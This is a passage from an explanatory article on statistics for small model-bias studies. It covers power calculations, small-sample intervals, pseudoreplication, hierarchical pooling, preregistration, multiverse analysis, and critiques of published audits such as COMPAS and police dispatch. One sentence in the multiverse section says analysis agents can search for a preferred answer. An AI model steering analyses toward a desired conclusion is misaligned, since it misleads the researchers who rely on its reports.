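Basic screening is a poor choice here because it raises many more false flags than the certifying test and finds hardly any more violations. Stronger screening finds many more violations. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by 0.25 and the rest were exactly at it, stronger screening found 58 percent of the violations, and the certifying test found 19 percent. On average, 16 percent of stronger screening's flags were false, compared with 4 percent of the certifying test's. Tang and colleagues state that Benjamini-Hochberg does not guarantee a limit on false flags when auditors combine it with the screening tests.

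The certifying test had a clearer advantage over the ordinary t-test when scores were skewed. With half the groups 0.10 above the tolerance, it found 47 percent of the violations, compared with 13 percent for the t-test. Both tests kept false flags below 5 percent.

The screening tests have a design problem. They split a group's observations into two halves, pair observations across the halves, and use the differences within pairs as part of the evidence. These differences average zero no matter how biased the model is, so a group well within the tolerance still triggers an alert about 5 percent of the time, for reasons unrelated to its gap.

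The certifying test with a looser cut-off would be a simpler screen. By the paper's large-sample formulas, the stronger screening test has a 12.6 percent chance of flagging a group exactly at the tolerance. If the certifying test would catch a violation half the time at the 5 percent level, the stronger screening test would catch it 62 percent of the time. The certifying test with a 12.6 percent cut-off would catch it 69 percent of the time, and would raise fewer false alerts than the screening test for groups well within the tolerance.

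None of these tests can show that a model is fair, which still requires an equivalence test.

The team also applied its method to COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, a larger share of Black than white defendants went on to reoffend. The certifying test showed with 90 percent confidence that this gap was at least 2.5 percentage points. The test therefore certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3.

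Among white women under 25 with a high-risk rating, the share who reoffended was at least 15.4 points below the overall average, with 90 percent confidence. But this was the most extreme result among many subgroups of women, and the team did not correct for testing so many, so the evidence is weaker than the 90 percent figure suggests.

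## How can bias be estimated when groups or prompt sets are small?

A team needs enough data to establish either that a model violates a fairness criterion or that it is fair. Prompts for language models are usually inexpensive, so the team can often work out in advance how many it needs.

### How many prompts a gap requires

Suppose a model says yes to a share p₁ of n prompts about one group and to a share p₂ of n different prompts about another. The standard error of the gap is

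sqrt(p₁(1-p₁)/n + p₂(1-p₂)/n)

With rates near 50 percent and 100 prompts per group, this is about 7 percentage points, so only an observed gap of about 14 points or more is significant. If the true gap were exactly 14 points, about half of all studies would miss it. For 80 percent power, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1-p₁) + p₂(1-p₂)) / (p₁-p₂)²

Detecting a 5-point gap between rates near 50 percent requires 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 prompts per group. Halving the gap quadruples that number. A Bonferroni correction for ten group pairs raises the requirement for the 5-point gap to about 2,660 prompts per group.

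Asking about both groups in otherwise identical prompts can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. The variance of the gap is then (share of prompts where the answers differ - gap²)/n, so prompts that get the same answer for both groups add almost no noise. The table assumes 80 percent power and, for paired prompts, that the answers differ in 20 percent of cases, as in the hiring audit.

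| True gap | Separate prompts, per group | Paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 620 |
| 10 points | 390 | 150 |

The hiring audit's interval for its ten-point gap ran from 1 to 19 points. With 100 separate scenarios for each name and rates near 50 percent, the same gap would have had an interval from -4 to 24 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions. Miller calculates that a correlation of 0.5 between their scores reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of half. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates sample sizes for separate prompts and can simulate the power of a comparison with correlated answers.

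### Where the figure of 11,903 sentences comes from

The Stanford AI Lab post gave a much higher requirement of more than 11,903 sentences for a five-point gap. The figure comes from Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, which uses Bernstein's inequality, a limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. The inequality holds for any sample size and does not assume a normal distribution, but its intervals are wide. An observed gap g is large enough to claim bias with 95 percent confidence if

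n > (2σ² + 2Cg/(3γ)) × ln(40) / g²

Here n is the total number of sentences, C is the largest possible cost of one mistake, γ is the share of sentences in the smaller group, and σ² is the variance. Ethayarajh sets C to 1, γ to 0.5 and σ² to its maximum of 4. WinoBias, then the largest dataset of its kind, has 3,160 sentences, so by this formula it can support a claim of bias only if the gap is at least 9.75 points.

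The assumed variance of 4 makes the required number of sentences too high. The method scores a correct answer as 0 and a mistake as 2 or -2, depending on the type of sentence. The variance can be 4 only if the model gets every sentence wrong, in which case there is no gap between the two types. If it gets half of them wrong, the variance is about 2 and the requirement falls to about 6,000 sentences. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference between two equal halves needs only about 1,540 sentences to exclude zero.

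Ethayarajh tested the method on a collection of texts in ten genres, treating each genre as a group. Even with samples of 100, the 95 percent intervals contained the true gap every time, another sign that they are wider than necessary.

The standard power calculation requires about 3,140 sentences in total to detect a five-point gap with 80 percent power, so WinoBias is just large enough. The warning is more accurate for smaller datasets, since a study with 500 sentences reaches 80 percent power only for gaps of about 12.5 points or more.

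### Intervals for fewer than a few hundred prompts

The ordinary formulas assume that the estimate's error is roughly normal. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the assumption can fail for small ones. They drew 100 true accuracy rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

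With 100 questions, the normal 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping, which resamples the observed data with replacement, were also too narrow.

The normal interval is worst for rates near 0 or 100 percent. If a model refuses 2 percent of requests, a test with 100 prompts will produce no refusals about 13 percent of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.

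Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution. Suppose a model says yes to 8 of 10 prompts about a small group. The Bayesian calculation is short:

1. Before seeing the data, treat every yes rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. This is the distribution Beta(1, 1).
2. Add the 8 yes answers to the first number and the 2 no answers to the second, which gives Beta(9, 3).
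3. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of this distribution, which are 48 and 94 percent.

| Method | 8 yes answers out of 10 | 10 yes answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 55% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| Beta, all rates equally likely | 48% to 94% | 72% to 99.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson ("exact") | 44% to 97% | 69% to 100% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, but is usually wider than it needs to be.

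A computer can estimate the gap between two groups by drawing many values from each group's distribution and subtracting them. If 60 of 100 prompts about a comparison group get a yes, that group's distribution is Beta(61, 41). The observed gap is 20 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from roughly -13 to 37 points. About 87 percent of the differences are above zero, which under these assumptions is the probability that the small group has the higher rate.

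The main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. In further simulations where the true rates did not follow that prior, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal interval's. The Wilson interval did about as well and needs no prior, so it is a good default for a single rate.

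Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 items. This cut-off is partly a judgment call, but it is sensible for bias studies because ten prompts leave a range of 46 points even for a single group.

Some studies use another language model as a judge to score the answers, which adds an error that more prompts cannot remove. If the judge scores text about one group slightly too low, a larger sample makes the false gap more statistically significant. Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement, this risk is highest when the judge agrees almost perfectly with people. Researchers can have people score a random subset, estimate the judge's error from it and correct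 the result.

### Fifty answers to one prompt are not fifty prompts

If a team runs each of 20 prompts 50 times and treats the 1,000 answers as independent, it commits what Lin calls pseudoreplication, because the repeated answers provide very little information about other prompts.

Miller separates the variation between prompts from the variation between answers to the same prompt. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

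(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Suppose the prompts' true yes rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The variance between prompts is then 1/12, and the average variance within a prompt is 1/6. With 20 prompts and 50 answers to each, the standard error of the average yes rate is 6.6 points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 points. The 1,000 answers give about the same precision as 58 answers to 58 different prompts, and collecting more answers to the same 20 prompts could not raise this number above 60.

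The same problem arises whenever questions come in related groups, or clusters. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.9 times the naive one for a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. The correct confidence intervals would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

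As with training runs, the simplest solution is to reduce each prompt to one number. If both groups appear in the same 20 prompts, the team can calculate the gap between them within each prompt and run a t-test on the 20 gaps. The team can also use a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between answers to the same prompt, or a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, as evalci does.

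Clustering corrections need a reasonable number of clusters to work well. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of clustered questions and found that even normal intervals with clustered standard errors were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage, although it was again favored because it matched the process that generated the data.

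Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness in its answers. The model would then always give its most likely answer, so a prompt with a 60 percent yes rate would become one with a 100 percent yes rate, which changes the behaviour under study. In the example above, a temperature of zero would also triple the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the model answers in a single word, the team can instead read its probability of saying yes directly, which is equivalent to asking each prompt infinitely many times.

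### Pulling group estimates towards the average

Estimating each group separately ignores what the other groups reveal. If nine groups have yes rates near 60 percent and a tenth has a rate of 30 percent from only ten prompts, the tenth result is probably partly bad luck. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, uses this information by treating the groups' true rates as draws from a common distribution. In its simplest form,

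pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1-w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the group's estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. The noisier the group's own estimate, the more the model relies on the average.

Suppose the overall average is 60 percent, τ is 5 points, and two groups each have an observed rate of 30 percent. For the group with 400 prompts, s is about 2.4 points, w is 0.81 and the pooled estimate is 36 percent. For the group with ten prompts, s is about 15.5 points, w is 0.09 and the pooled estimate is 57 percent.

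Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that such models usually make corrections unnecessary. Corrections such as Bonferroni's leave the estimates alone and widen the intervals. Pooling moves the estimates closer together, which shrinks the gaps between groups faster than it shrinks their standard errors. For two groups with the same standard error s, the ratio of the gap to its standard error falls by a factor of

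1 / sqrt(1 + s²/τ²)

If s and τ are equal, a ratio of 2.5 falls to about 1.8 and is no longer significant. If the true differences between groups are large, τ is large and the ratio barely changes.

Their best-known example uses eight schools that each ran an experiment on coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test. School A's estimated benefit was 28 points with a standard error of 15, and pooling reduced it to 11. Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 similar sets of experiments in which the schools' true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points:

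| Result | Separate estimates | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one significant difference between schools | 47% | 5% |
| Share of all comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant differences in the right direction | 63% | 89% |

More than a third of the significant differences between separate estimates had the wrong sign. The hierarchical model avoided most of these errors but detected very few differences, even though every pair of schools truly differed.

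A hierarchical model can detect more differences than a standard correction does when the true differences are larger. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states, the hierarchical model identified more clear differences than a method that controls the false discovery rate.

This is a strong case for pooling when there are many similar groups, but the model does not guarantee a false positive rate of 5 percent or less in every setting. It also has to estimate τ from the data, which is difficult with only five demographic groups. In the schools example, the most likely value of τ was zero, and software that used only that value would have given all eight schools the same effect. The full Bayesian analysis avoids this by averaging over the plausible values of τ.

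### When pooling hides a real bias

The main danger of pooling is that it can hide a serious bias in how the model treats a small group. If the model's true yes rate for the group with ten prompts is 30 percent, the pooled estimate of 57 percent is 27 points too high. The pooled interval, if the overall average and τ are known, runs from 48 to 66 percent and excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval from the group's own data runs from 11 to 60 percent and includes it.

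Pooling reduces the average error across all groups, but the estimate for a small group that differs from the rest can still be inaccurate. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, propose a principle called minimal justice, under which the standard of fairness should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. They criticize an older method that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population could never fail the test, even if the model were wrong about every member.

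Hierarchical models are less vulnerable to this criticism because the weight depends on the amount of data, not on the group's share of the population. In the example, 400 prompts were enough to bring the estimate down to 36 percent. Teams that write their own prompts can therefore largely avoid the problem by testing small groups as thoroughly as large ones, though this is often impossible for teams that rely on medical or court records.

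Gelman and colleagues also note that simple pooling assumes there is no prior reason to expect one group to differ from the others. If researchers suspect that a model treats a particular group worse, they should include that in the statistical model. Showing the separate estimates next to the pooled ones lets readers see which groups' estimates pooling changed most.

### Groups defined by several attributes

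Groups shrink quickly when researchers combine attributes such as race, gender and age. Himmelreich and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which make 2,592 combinations. Even 10,000 records would average fewer than four per combination.

Sampling noise inflates the measured gap between the highest and lowest groups, and *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that it also inflates other common summaries of disparity. Bootstrapping does not solve the problem because it adds further noise.

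One approach is to estimate the effect of each attribute instead of estimating bias separately for every combination. Three attributes with three, four and five categories make 60 combinations, but a model that adds their effects needs only ten numbers. Herlihy and Dudík (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, found that regression gave considerably more accurate estimates than treating each group separately, especially for small groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) reports similar gains in stability from a hierarchical regression.

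A purely additive model cannot detect, for example, a bias that affects Black women but not Black men or white women. Researchers can include interactions between attributes, but estimating them requires enough data for each combination. Herlihy and Dudík use goodness-of-fit tests to check which factors the model needs.

#### Assuming fairness or unfairness

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests of whether a model is accurate enough for every group. The "optimist's" test assumes that the model is fair unless the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist's" test assumes the opposite. For a group of n people with observed accuracy m, the tests use the upper and lower limits of

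m ± 1.64 × sqrt(m(1-m)/n)

If a model is 80 percent accurate on a group of 25 people, the upper and lower limits on its accuracy are 93 and 67 percent. If the required accuracy is 75 percent, the optimist, who uses the upper limit, would not call the model unfair, while the pessimist, who uses the lower limit, would not call it fair.

The optimist's test could give developers an incentive to collect less data, since a small sample rarely proves unfairness. To check, Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of data from standard fairness datasets. The upper and lower limits both tended to rise, so they concluded that developers had no such incentive in practice. But the models also became more accurate with more training data. In an audit of a finished model, extra test data would normally lower the upper limit, so developers would still have an incentive to collect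 less.

The formula also has the same flaw as other intervals based on the normal approximation. If a group has one member and the model classifies that person correctly, both limits are 100 percent, so the pessimist would accept this as proof of perfect accuracy. A Wilson lower limit at the same confidence level would be 27 percent.

#### A test that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's rate of favourable decisions with the rate for everyone else. It uses a normal approximation if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. With the default settings, the Bayesian method is equivalent to subtracting two beta distributions, as in the example with 8 yes answers out of 10.

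They also calculate how large a group must be for any result to show that it is at a disadvantage. If half the population gets an unfavourable decision, a group of ten needs at least nine such decisions to show a disadvantage. Eight are not enough, because the interval of 48 to 94 percent still includes 50 percent. If 90 percent of the population gets an unfavourable decision, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions.

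The team evaluated their test on COMPAS and census income data. They split each dataset at random 20 times, trained a classifier on each split and compared their test with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule found a violation in about half the splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. In a large census group, their test found a significant gap that was too small for the fixed rule to flag.

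These results show that the method is more consistent, but they don't show that it is always right, because nobody knows the true gaps in these datasets. A test that never has enough data to detect a bias would also be consistent, because it would report no detectable bias every time.

#### Counting only the disparity beyond sampling noise

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) uses these intervals to compute a score called the significant excess. If a group's interval includes zero, its score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A 20-point gap with an interval from 5 to 35 scores 5, while the same gap with an interval from -13 to 37 scores 0. The overall score is the average across groups.

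The paper also introduces SAFER, a training method that mainly penalises gaps with statistical support in the training data. Its experiments compare SAFER with a penalty on all observed gaps, using five datasets with 32 to 285 groups. The table shows the lowest prediction error, measured as log loss, among settings that at least halved the significant excess.

| Dataset | SAFER | Penalty on all gaps |
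|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| Public health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER has the lowest error on all five, although the difference on the German data is within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER because it uses the score that SAFER was designed to reduce. The two methods also differ in how they turn probabilities into decisions, so the table does not isolate the benefit of ignoring noise.

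A separate experiment compared SAFER with and without its significance threshold. The German data contain almost no statistically significant gaps, and with the threshold, SAFER's error stayed near 0.53 even under a strong fairness penalty. Without it, the error rose to about 0.69, which is what a model would get by giving every applicant a 50 percent chance. The model had lost all its predictive value to remove gaps that may have been noise. On the COMPAS data, removing the threshold made no difference.

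The significant excess is less suitable as the only measure in an audit. Its intervals do not correct for multiple tests, so about 11 of 228 unbiased groups would still score above zero. A more serious problem is that less test data widens the intervals and usually lowers the score, so a developer could make a model look fairer by testing it less thoroughly. Dividing people into smaller groups can have the same effect. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go undetected, in which case SAFER may do little to reduce it.

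## What should a small study of model bias report?

Readers can judge a small bias study only if they know what each test counted as an observation, how many tests the researchers ran, and which tests they planned. Six steps, taken in order, provide this information:

1. State the claim and the unit of analysis, because a test that counts prompts cannot support a claim about new training runs or other models.
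2. Name the main group pairs, bias measure and checkpoint in advance, because choosing them after seeing the results makes false positives much more likely.
3. Use a power calculation to choose the number of seeds and prompts, because a study that is too small misses moderate biases and exaggerates the ones it finds.
4. Count every test, including those that never reach the paper, because readers cannot allow for tests they do not know about.
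5. Report each effect size with its interval, exact p-value and correction, because significance alone doesn't show how large a gap is.
6. Publish every result, including the non-significant ones, with the model's answer to each prompt, so that others can redo the analysis with a different unit or family of tests.

The checkpoint belongs in the second step because scores fluctuate from one training step to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) treated this fluctuation as noise in benchmark scores and found that averaging over several checkpoints consistently helped. A bias study could name the average score over the last few checkpoints as its main score.

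### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules before they collect the data. Readers can then see which analyses they chose afterwards.

In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) preregistered a study of how language models treat Iraqi social groups. They have not tested any models yet, but their plan covers most of the steps above. The unit of analysis is either a group of matched prompts built from one template or a single ambiguous question, never a single response. The plan lists four hypotheses, applies Holm's correction separately to the tests of each one, and specifies which comparisons will remain descriptive, such as any between two named models.

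The researchers also calculated how large a bias the study could detect. One test uses 50 pairs of requests that differ only in the group they mention, and checks whether the model refuses one version more often. If the model refuses exactly one request in 30 percent of the pairs, only those 15 pairs provide evidence. The test then has 80 percent power only if about 84 percent of those refusals are of requests mentioning the same group. An earlier plan with 30 pairs would have required 91 percent, so they added 20 more pairs.

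Alseelawi and Aljumaily also had to decide what counts as chance. Some questions ask which of two people did something, with "cannot be determined" as a third option. A model that never picks the third option and guesses between the two people will choose the stereotyped person half the time. Testing against one third, the rate for a random choice among three options, would make this model look biased. They therefore looked only at answers that name a person and tested against one half.

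Their plan accepts a hypothesis for a model only if the result is significant in two complete runs. Repeating the run guards against random variation in the model's answers, but not against an unlucky set of prompts, because both runs use the same prompts.

Researchers should also check their prompts before they finalize the plan. Alseelawi's own review found problems with 24 of 25 early templates. Three prompts told the model to do what the test was supposed to observe, such as presenting both sides.

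Analysis plans often change once the data arrive. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, includes a table that lists each registered test next to the one the team ran. For the first hypothesis, the team planned to average the scores within each scenario and exclude empty outputs. It instead analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4, when the hypothesis required a median above 0.5. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models pass and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). Few readers would have noticed the change in the unit of analysis without the table.

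In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the planned t-tests failed because many answers were at the top or bottom of the scale. The team switched to tests that do not assume a normal distribution and, where no test applied, used a descriptive analysis that the original plan had specified as a fallback. Bias studies need a similar fallback because a model may well give the same answer to every version of a prompt.

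Researchers who did not preregister can still explain when they made their choices. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) discloses that the team finalized the first study's two hypotheses after seeing the results, and added its equivalence analyses after a review of the first draft. It therefore asks readers to treat that study's analyses as exploratory.

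### Multiverse analysis

A preregistered plan usually commits to one analysis even when others are equally reasonable. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible version and report all the results. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues, who applied it to choices about data processing.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, used the method to study fairness in models that predict who has public health insurance in the United States. They combined nine design choices, such as model type and how to group ages, to produce 61,440 models. They evaluated each model in 28 ways by varying three more choices: how to group people by race, whether to leave out small groups, and which part of the population to test on.

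Their fairness score is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair. Changing only the evaluation changed the score by at least 0.9 for 94.51 percent of the models. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the default evaluation and 0 under another.

Small groups probably explain much of this range. Some evaluations compare every racial group and report the widest gap, and the smallest group makes up about 0.01 percent of the data. If a group has one insured person in the test set, its true positive rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Some of the choices are also hard to defend, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage one of them, leaving out small groups. The result is good evidence that a developer could pick an evaluation to make a model look fair, but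 reasonable evaluations may disagree by less than 0.9.

*IPMAN* describes a dispute over how to interpret a multiverse. Some researchers use the spread of estimates to judge whether a finding is robust, while others mainly want to know which choices change the result. The second use is safer because the analyses all use the same data, so if 90 of 100 find a gap, they don't count as 90 independent confirmations. A team could also raise that share by adding variants of a favourable choice. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) cites a method for testing across a whole multiverse while controlling for the number of analyses.

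AI agents now make such analyses much easier to produce. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) logged 4,392 analyses that agents ran on one survey question about immigration and welfare. Agents with opposing personas did not make their analytic choices at random, and some choices consistently shifted the conclusion. Anyone who uses agents to analyse a bias study should keep every analysis the agents run, because an agent can search for a preferred answer as easily as it can map the alternatives.

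A small bias study needs far fewer analyses. Three sets of templates, two ways to count refusals and two ways to average the answers would give 12 results, which fit in one table.

### What checklists and official guidance ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers error bars and statistical significance. The checklist guidelines, reprinted in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026), call for authors to state what variation the error bars reflect, how they calculated them and what they assumed. The guidelines do not call for authors to report how many tests they ran or whether they corrected for multiple comparisons.

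A study can also report statistics but omit the most important uncertainty, which is how precisely it measured an average across questions. *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of privacy and security advice, reports p-values for all its tests and the standard deviation of responses to each question. That standard deviation shows only how much the responses vary.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checklist asks whether authors report descriptive statistics, such as error bars. It also asks whether they make clear if a result is a maximum, an average or a single run, which matters a great deal in a study of training.

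In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), it calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for suitably qualified claims.

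NIST's AI 800-3, introduced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Likewise, a difference that is significant on the hiring audit's 100 scenarios may not be significant across similar scenarios. NIST recommends that evaluators state which quantity they are estimating and what their statistical model assumes.

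The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in advance, consider statistical power and document each change to the procedure. These steps would also help a bias audit, but the guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most bias audits are tests of this kind.

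### Testing across several datasets

Researchers often repeat a comparison on several datasets and count how many give a significant result. In 2017, Rotem Dror and colleagues proposed a more reliable method, which estimates how many datasets show a real effect with at most a 5 percent chance of overstating the number. When the datasets may be related, the estimate equals the number of results that remain significant after Holm's correction.

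Suppose a bias appears in five datasets with p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.013, 0.04 and 0.30. Four are below 0.05, but only three pass Holm's correction, so the study can claim a real effect in at least three.

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, show why more than one dataset is useful. They asked two language models to rate how offensive texts were, then measured how well the ratings correlated with those of different demographic groups. They applied Holm's correction to the comparisons between groups. Across five datasets, the only consistent difference was that the models agreed more with white annotators than with Black ones. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.47 with white annotators and 0.42 with Black annotators in one dataset, and 0.67 and 0.42 in another. The difference between men and women changed direction between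 datasets.

Even the consistent difference could be due to group size, since White annotators outnumbered Black annotators in every dataset. An average over fewer people is noisier, which lowers its correlation with anything else. More datasets with the same imbalance would not remove this problem.

### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 percent, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers all kinds of benchmarks, so the rate among bias studies could be different.

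*evalci* cites a 2018 survey that found papers in ACL venues routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. NIST also says that many benchmark reports ignore the uncertainty that readers need to compare systems. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) attribute this partly to the time and cost of repeating experiments.

Bean and colleagues recommend that authors justify their sample size and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. They also suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each skipped item, which would show whether the team had considered that item.

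### An audit of police dispatch

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 19,800 responses, but many of its tests have far fewer independent observations. Eleven language models rated the urgency of emergency calls on a five-level scale. The study used 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin, and the two calls in each pair differed only in a cue about religion, gender or race. For example, one version of a call about a bag left in a subway station identified a man as Muslim and the other did not. The bias score is the difference between the average ratings of the two versions.

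Each of the 330 basic tests covers one model, one call and one language. In each test, the model rated both versions 30 times, with only ten different openings and closings, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", each used three times. A small p-value therefore shows that the gap would probably persist if the caller used other greetings.

The team's t-test treats all the ratings as independent, although the repeats add little information and both versions used the same greetings. Suppose a model rates the version with the cue one level higher for four of the ten greetings, gives the same rating in every other case, and doesn't vary across repeats. The t-test on 30 ratings per version then gives a p-value of about 0.00005. If each greeting counts as one observation, there are only four changes, all in the same direction, and the exact p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

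Some answers must have changed between the three repeats or been missing, because the paper reports bias scores such as 0.967 and 1.467. If all the repeats had matched, every score would be a multiple of 0.1. The team ran the models at temperature zero and attributes the variation within each test to the greetings, but Blackwell and colleagues found that some models vary even at temperature zero.

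The paper marks results as significant at three thresholds, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, and describes no correction for multiple tests. The thresholds do not replace a correction, because with 330 independent tests and no bias, the chance of at least one false positive is 28 percent even at 0.001. A Bonferroni correction would lower the cut-off to 0.00015. A sign-flipping test on ten greetings cannot give a p-value below about 0.002, so this design has too few greetings to correct for all 330 tests.

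The suitable unit depends on the claim:

| Claim | Unit of analysis | Number available |
|---|---|---|
| This model rates this call differently | greeting | 10 |
| Models in general rate this call differently | model | 11 |
| Models are more biased when a call is ambiguous | call | 15 |

The team also combined the 11 models for each call. For an English call about a man loitering near a monument, the religious cue lowered the average rating by 0.233 (p < 0.001). Claude's rating alone fell by 1.667, which accounts for about two thirds of the total change. A t-test with models as the unit could not give a p-value below about 0.13, whatever the other ten models scored. The published p-value must therefore come from a test that used individual responses as the unit, so it gives no evidence about models in general.

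The call about the subway bag is better evidence of a general pattern. In English, the cue raised the rating for nine models and lowered it for one. A sign test gives p = 0.021, uncorrected for the other calls and languages.

The paper's main finding is that bias appears mostly in ambiguous calls. The average size of the bias score was 0.015 for the six calls about violence in progress and 0.207 for the other nine. The reported p-value is about 0.0000000005, but it treats the 330 combinations as independent. If all six violent calls had bias scores smaller in size than those of all nine others, a permutation test on the 15 calls would give a p-value of 2/5,005, or about 0.0004.

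That would still be strong evidence if the team had sorted the calls by content beforehand. But the paper separates them by the size of their gaps and then notes that the six with small gaps describe violence. If the results determined the groups, a clear separation was guaranteed. The finding is still plausible, because the team designed the calls to vary in severity and every model gave the violent ones the same rating. A dated list of the ambiguous calls would have shown whether the team chose the groups before seeing the results.

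Guey and colleagues published their transcripts, responses and code, so anyone can rerun the tests with a different unit.

### The example study, reported twice

Suppose the example study finds that one group pair's prompt-based score rises over the five epochs with a single dip. A weak report might say:

> Bias rises with training (rho = 0.9, p = 0.037).

The p-value comes from the t formula, which is unreliable for five checkpoints. The sentence also leaves out the other tests and implies that the result applies to training in general. A sound report would say:

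> In one training run, the gap between groups A and B was 4.1, 5.0, 6.2, 5.9 and 7.3 percentage points after epochs 1 to 5 (rho = 0.9, exact two-sided p = 0.083). This p-value assumes independent checkpoints, which is doubtful within one run. The study tested 20 trends, covering ten group pairs and two measures. None was significant after Holm's correction, and with only five checkpoints none could have been. The study also ran 100 tests for gaps at single epochs. The supplement gives all 120 results and the answers to every prompt. The gap between A and B grew by 3.2 points from the first epoch to the last (95 percent interval 1.2 to 5.2, based on 2,000 paired prompts). This interval is not corrected for the choice of this pair from many. Of the 20 bias scores, 11 rose over training and nine fell. The measured gap between A and B widened in this run, but the study cannot show whether it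 would widen again with another seed.
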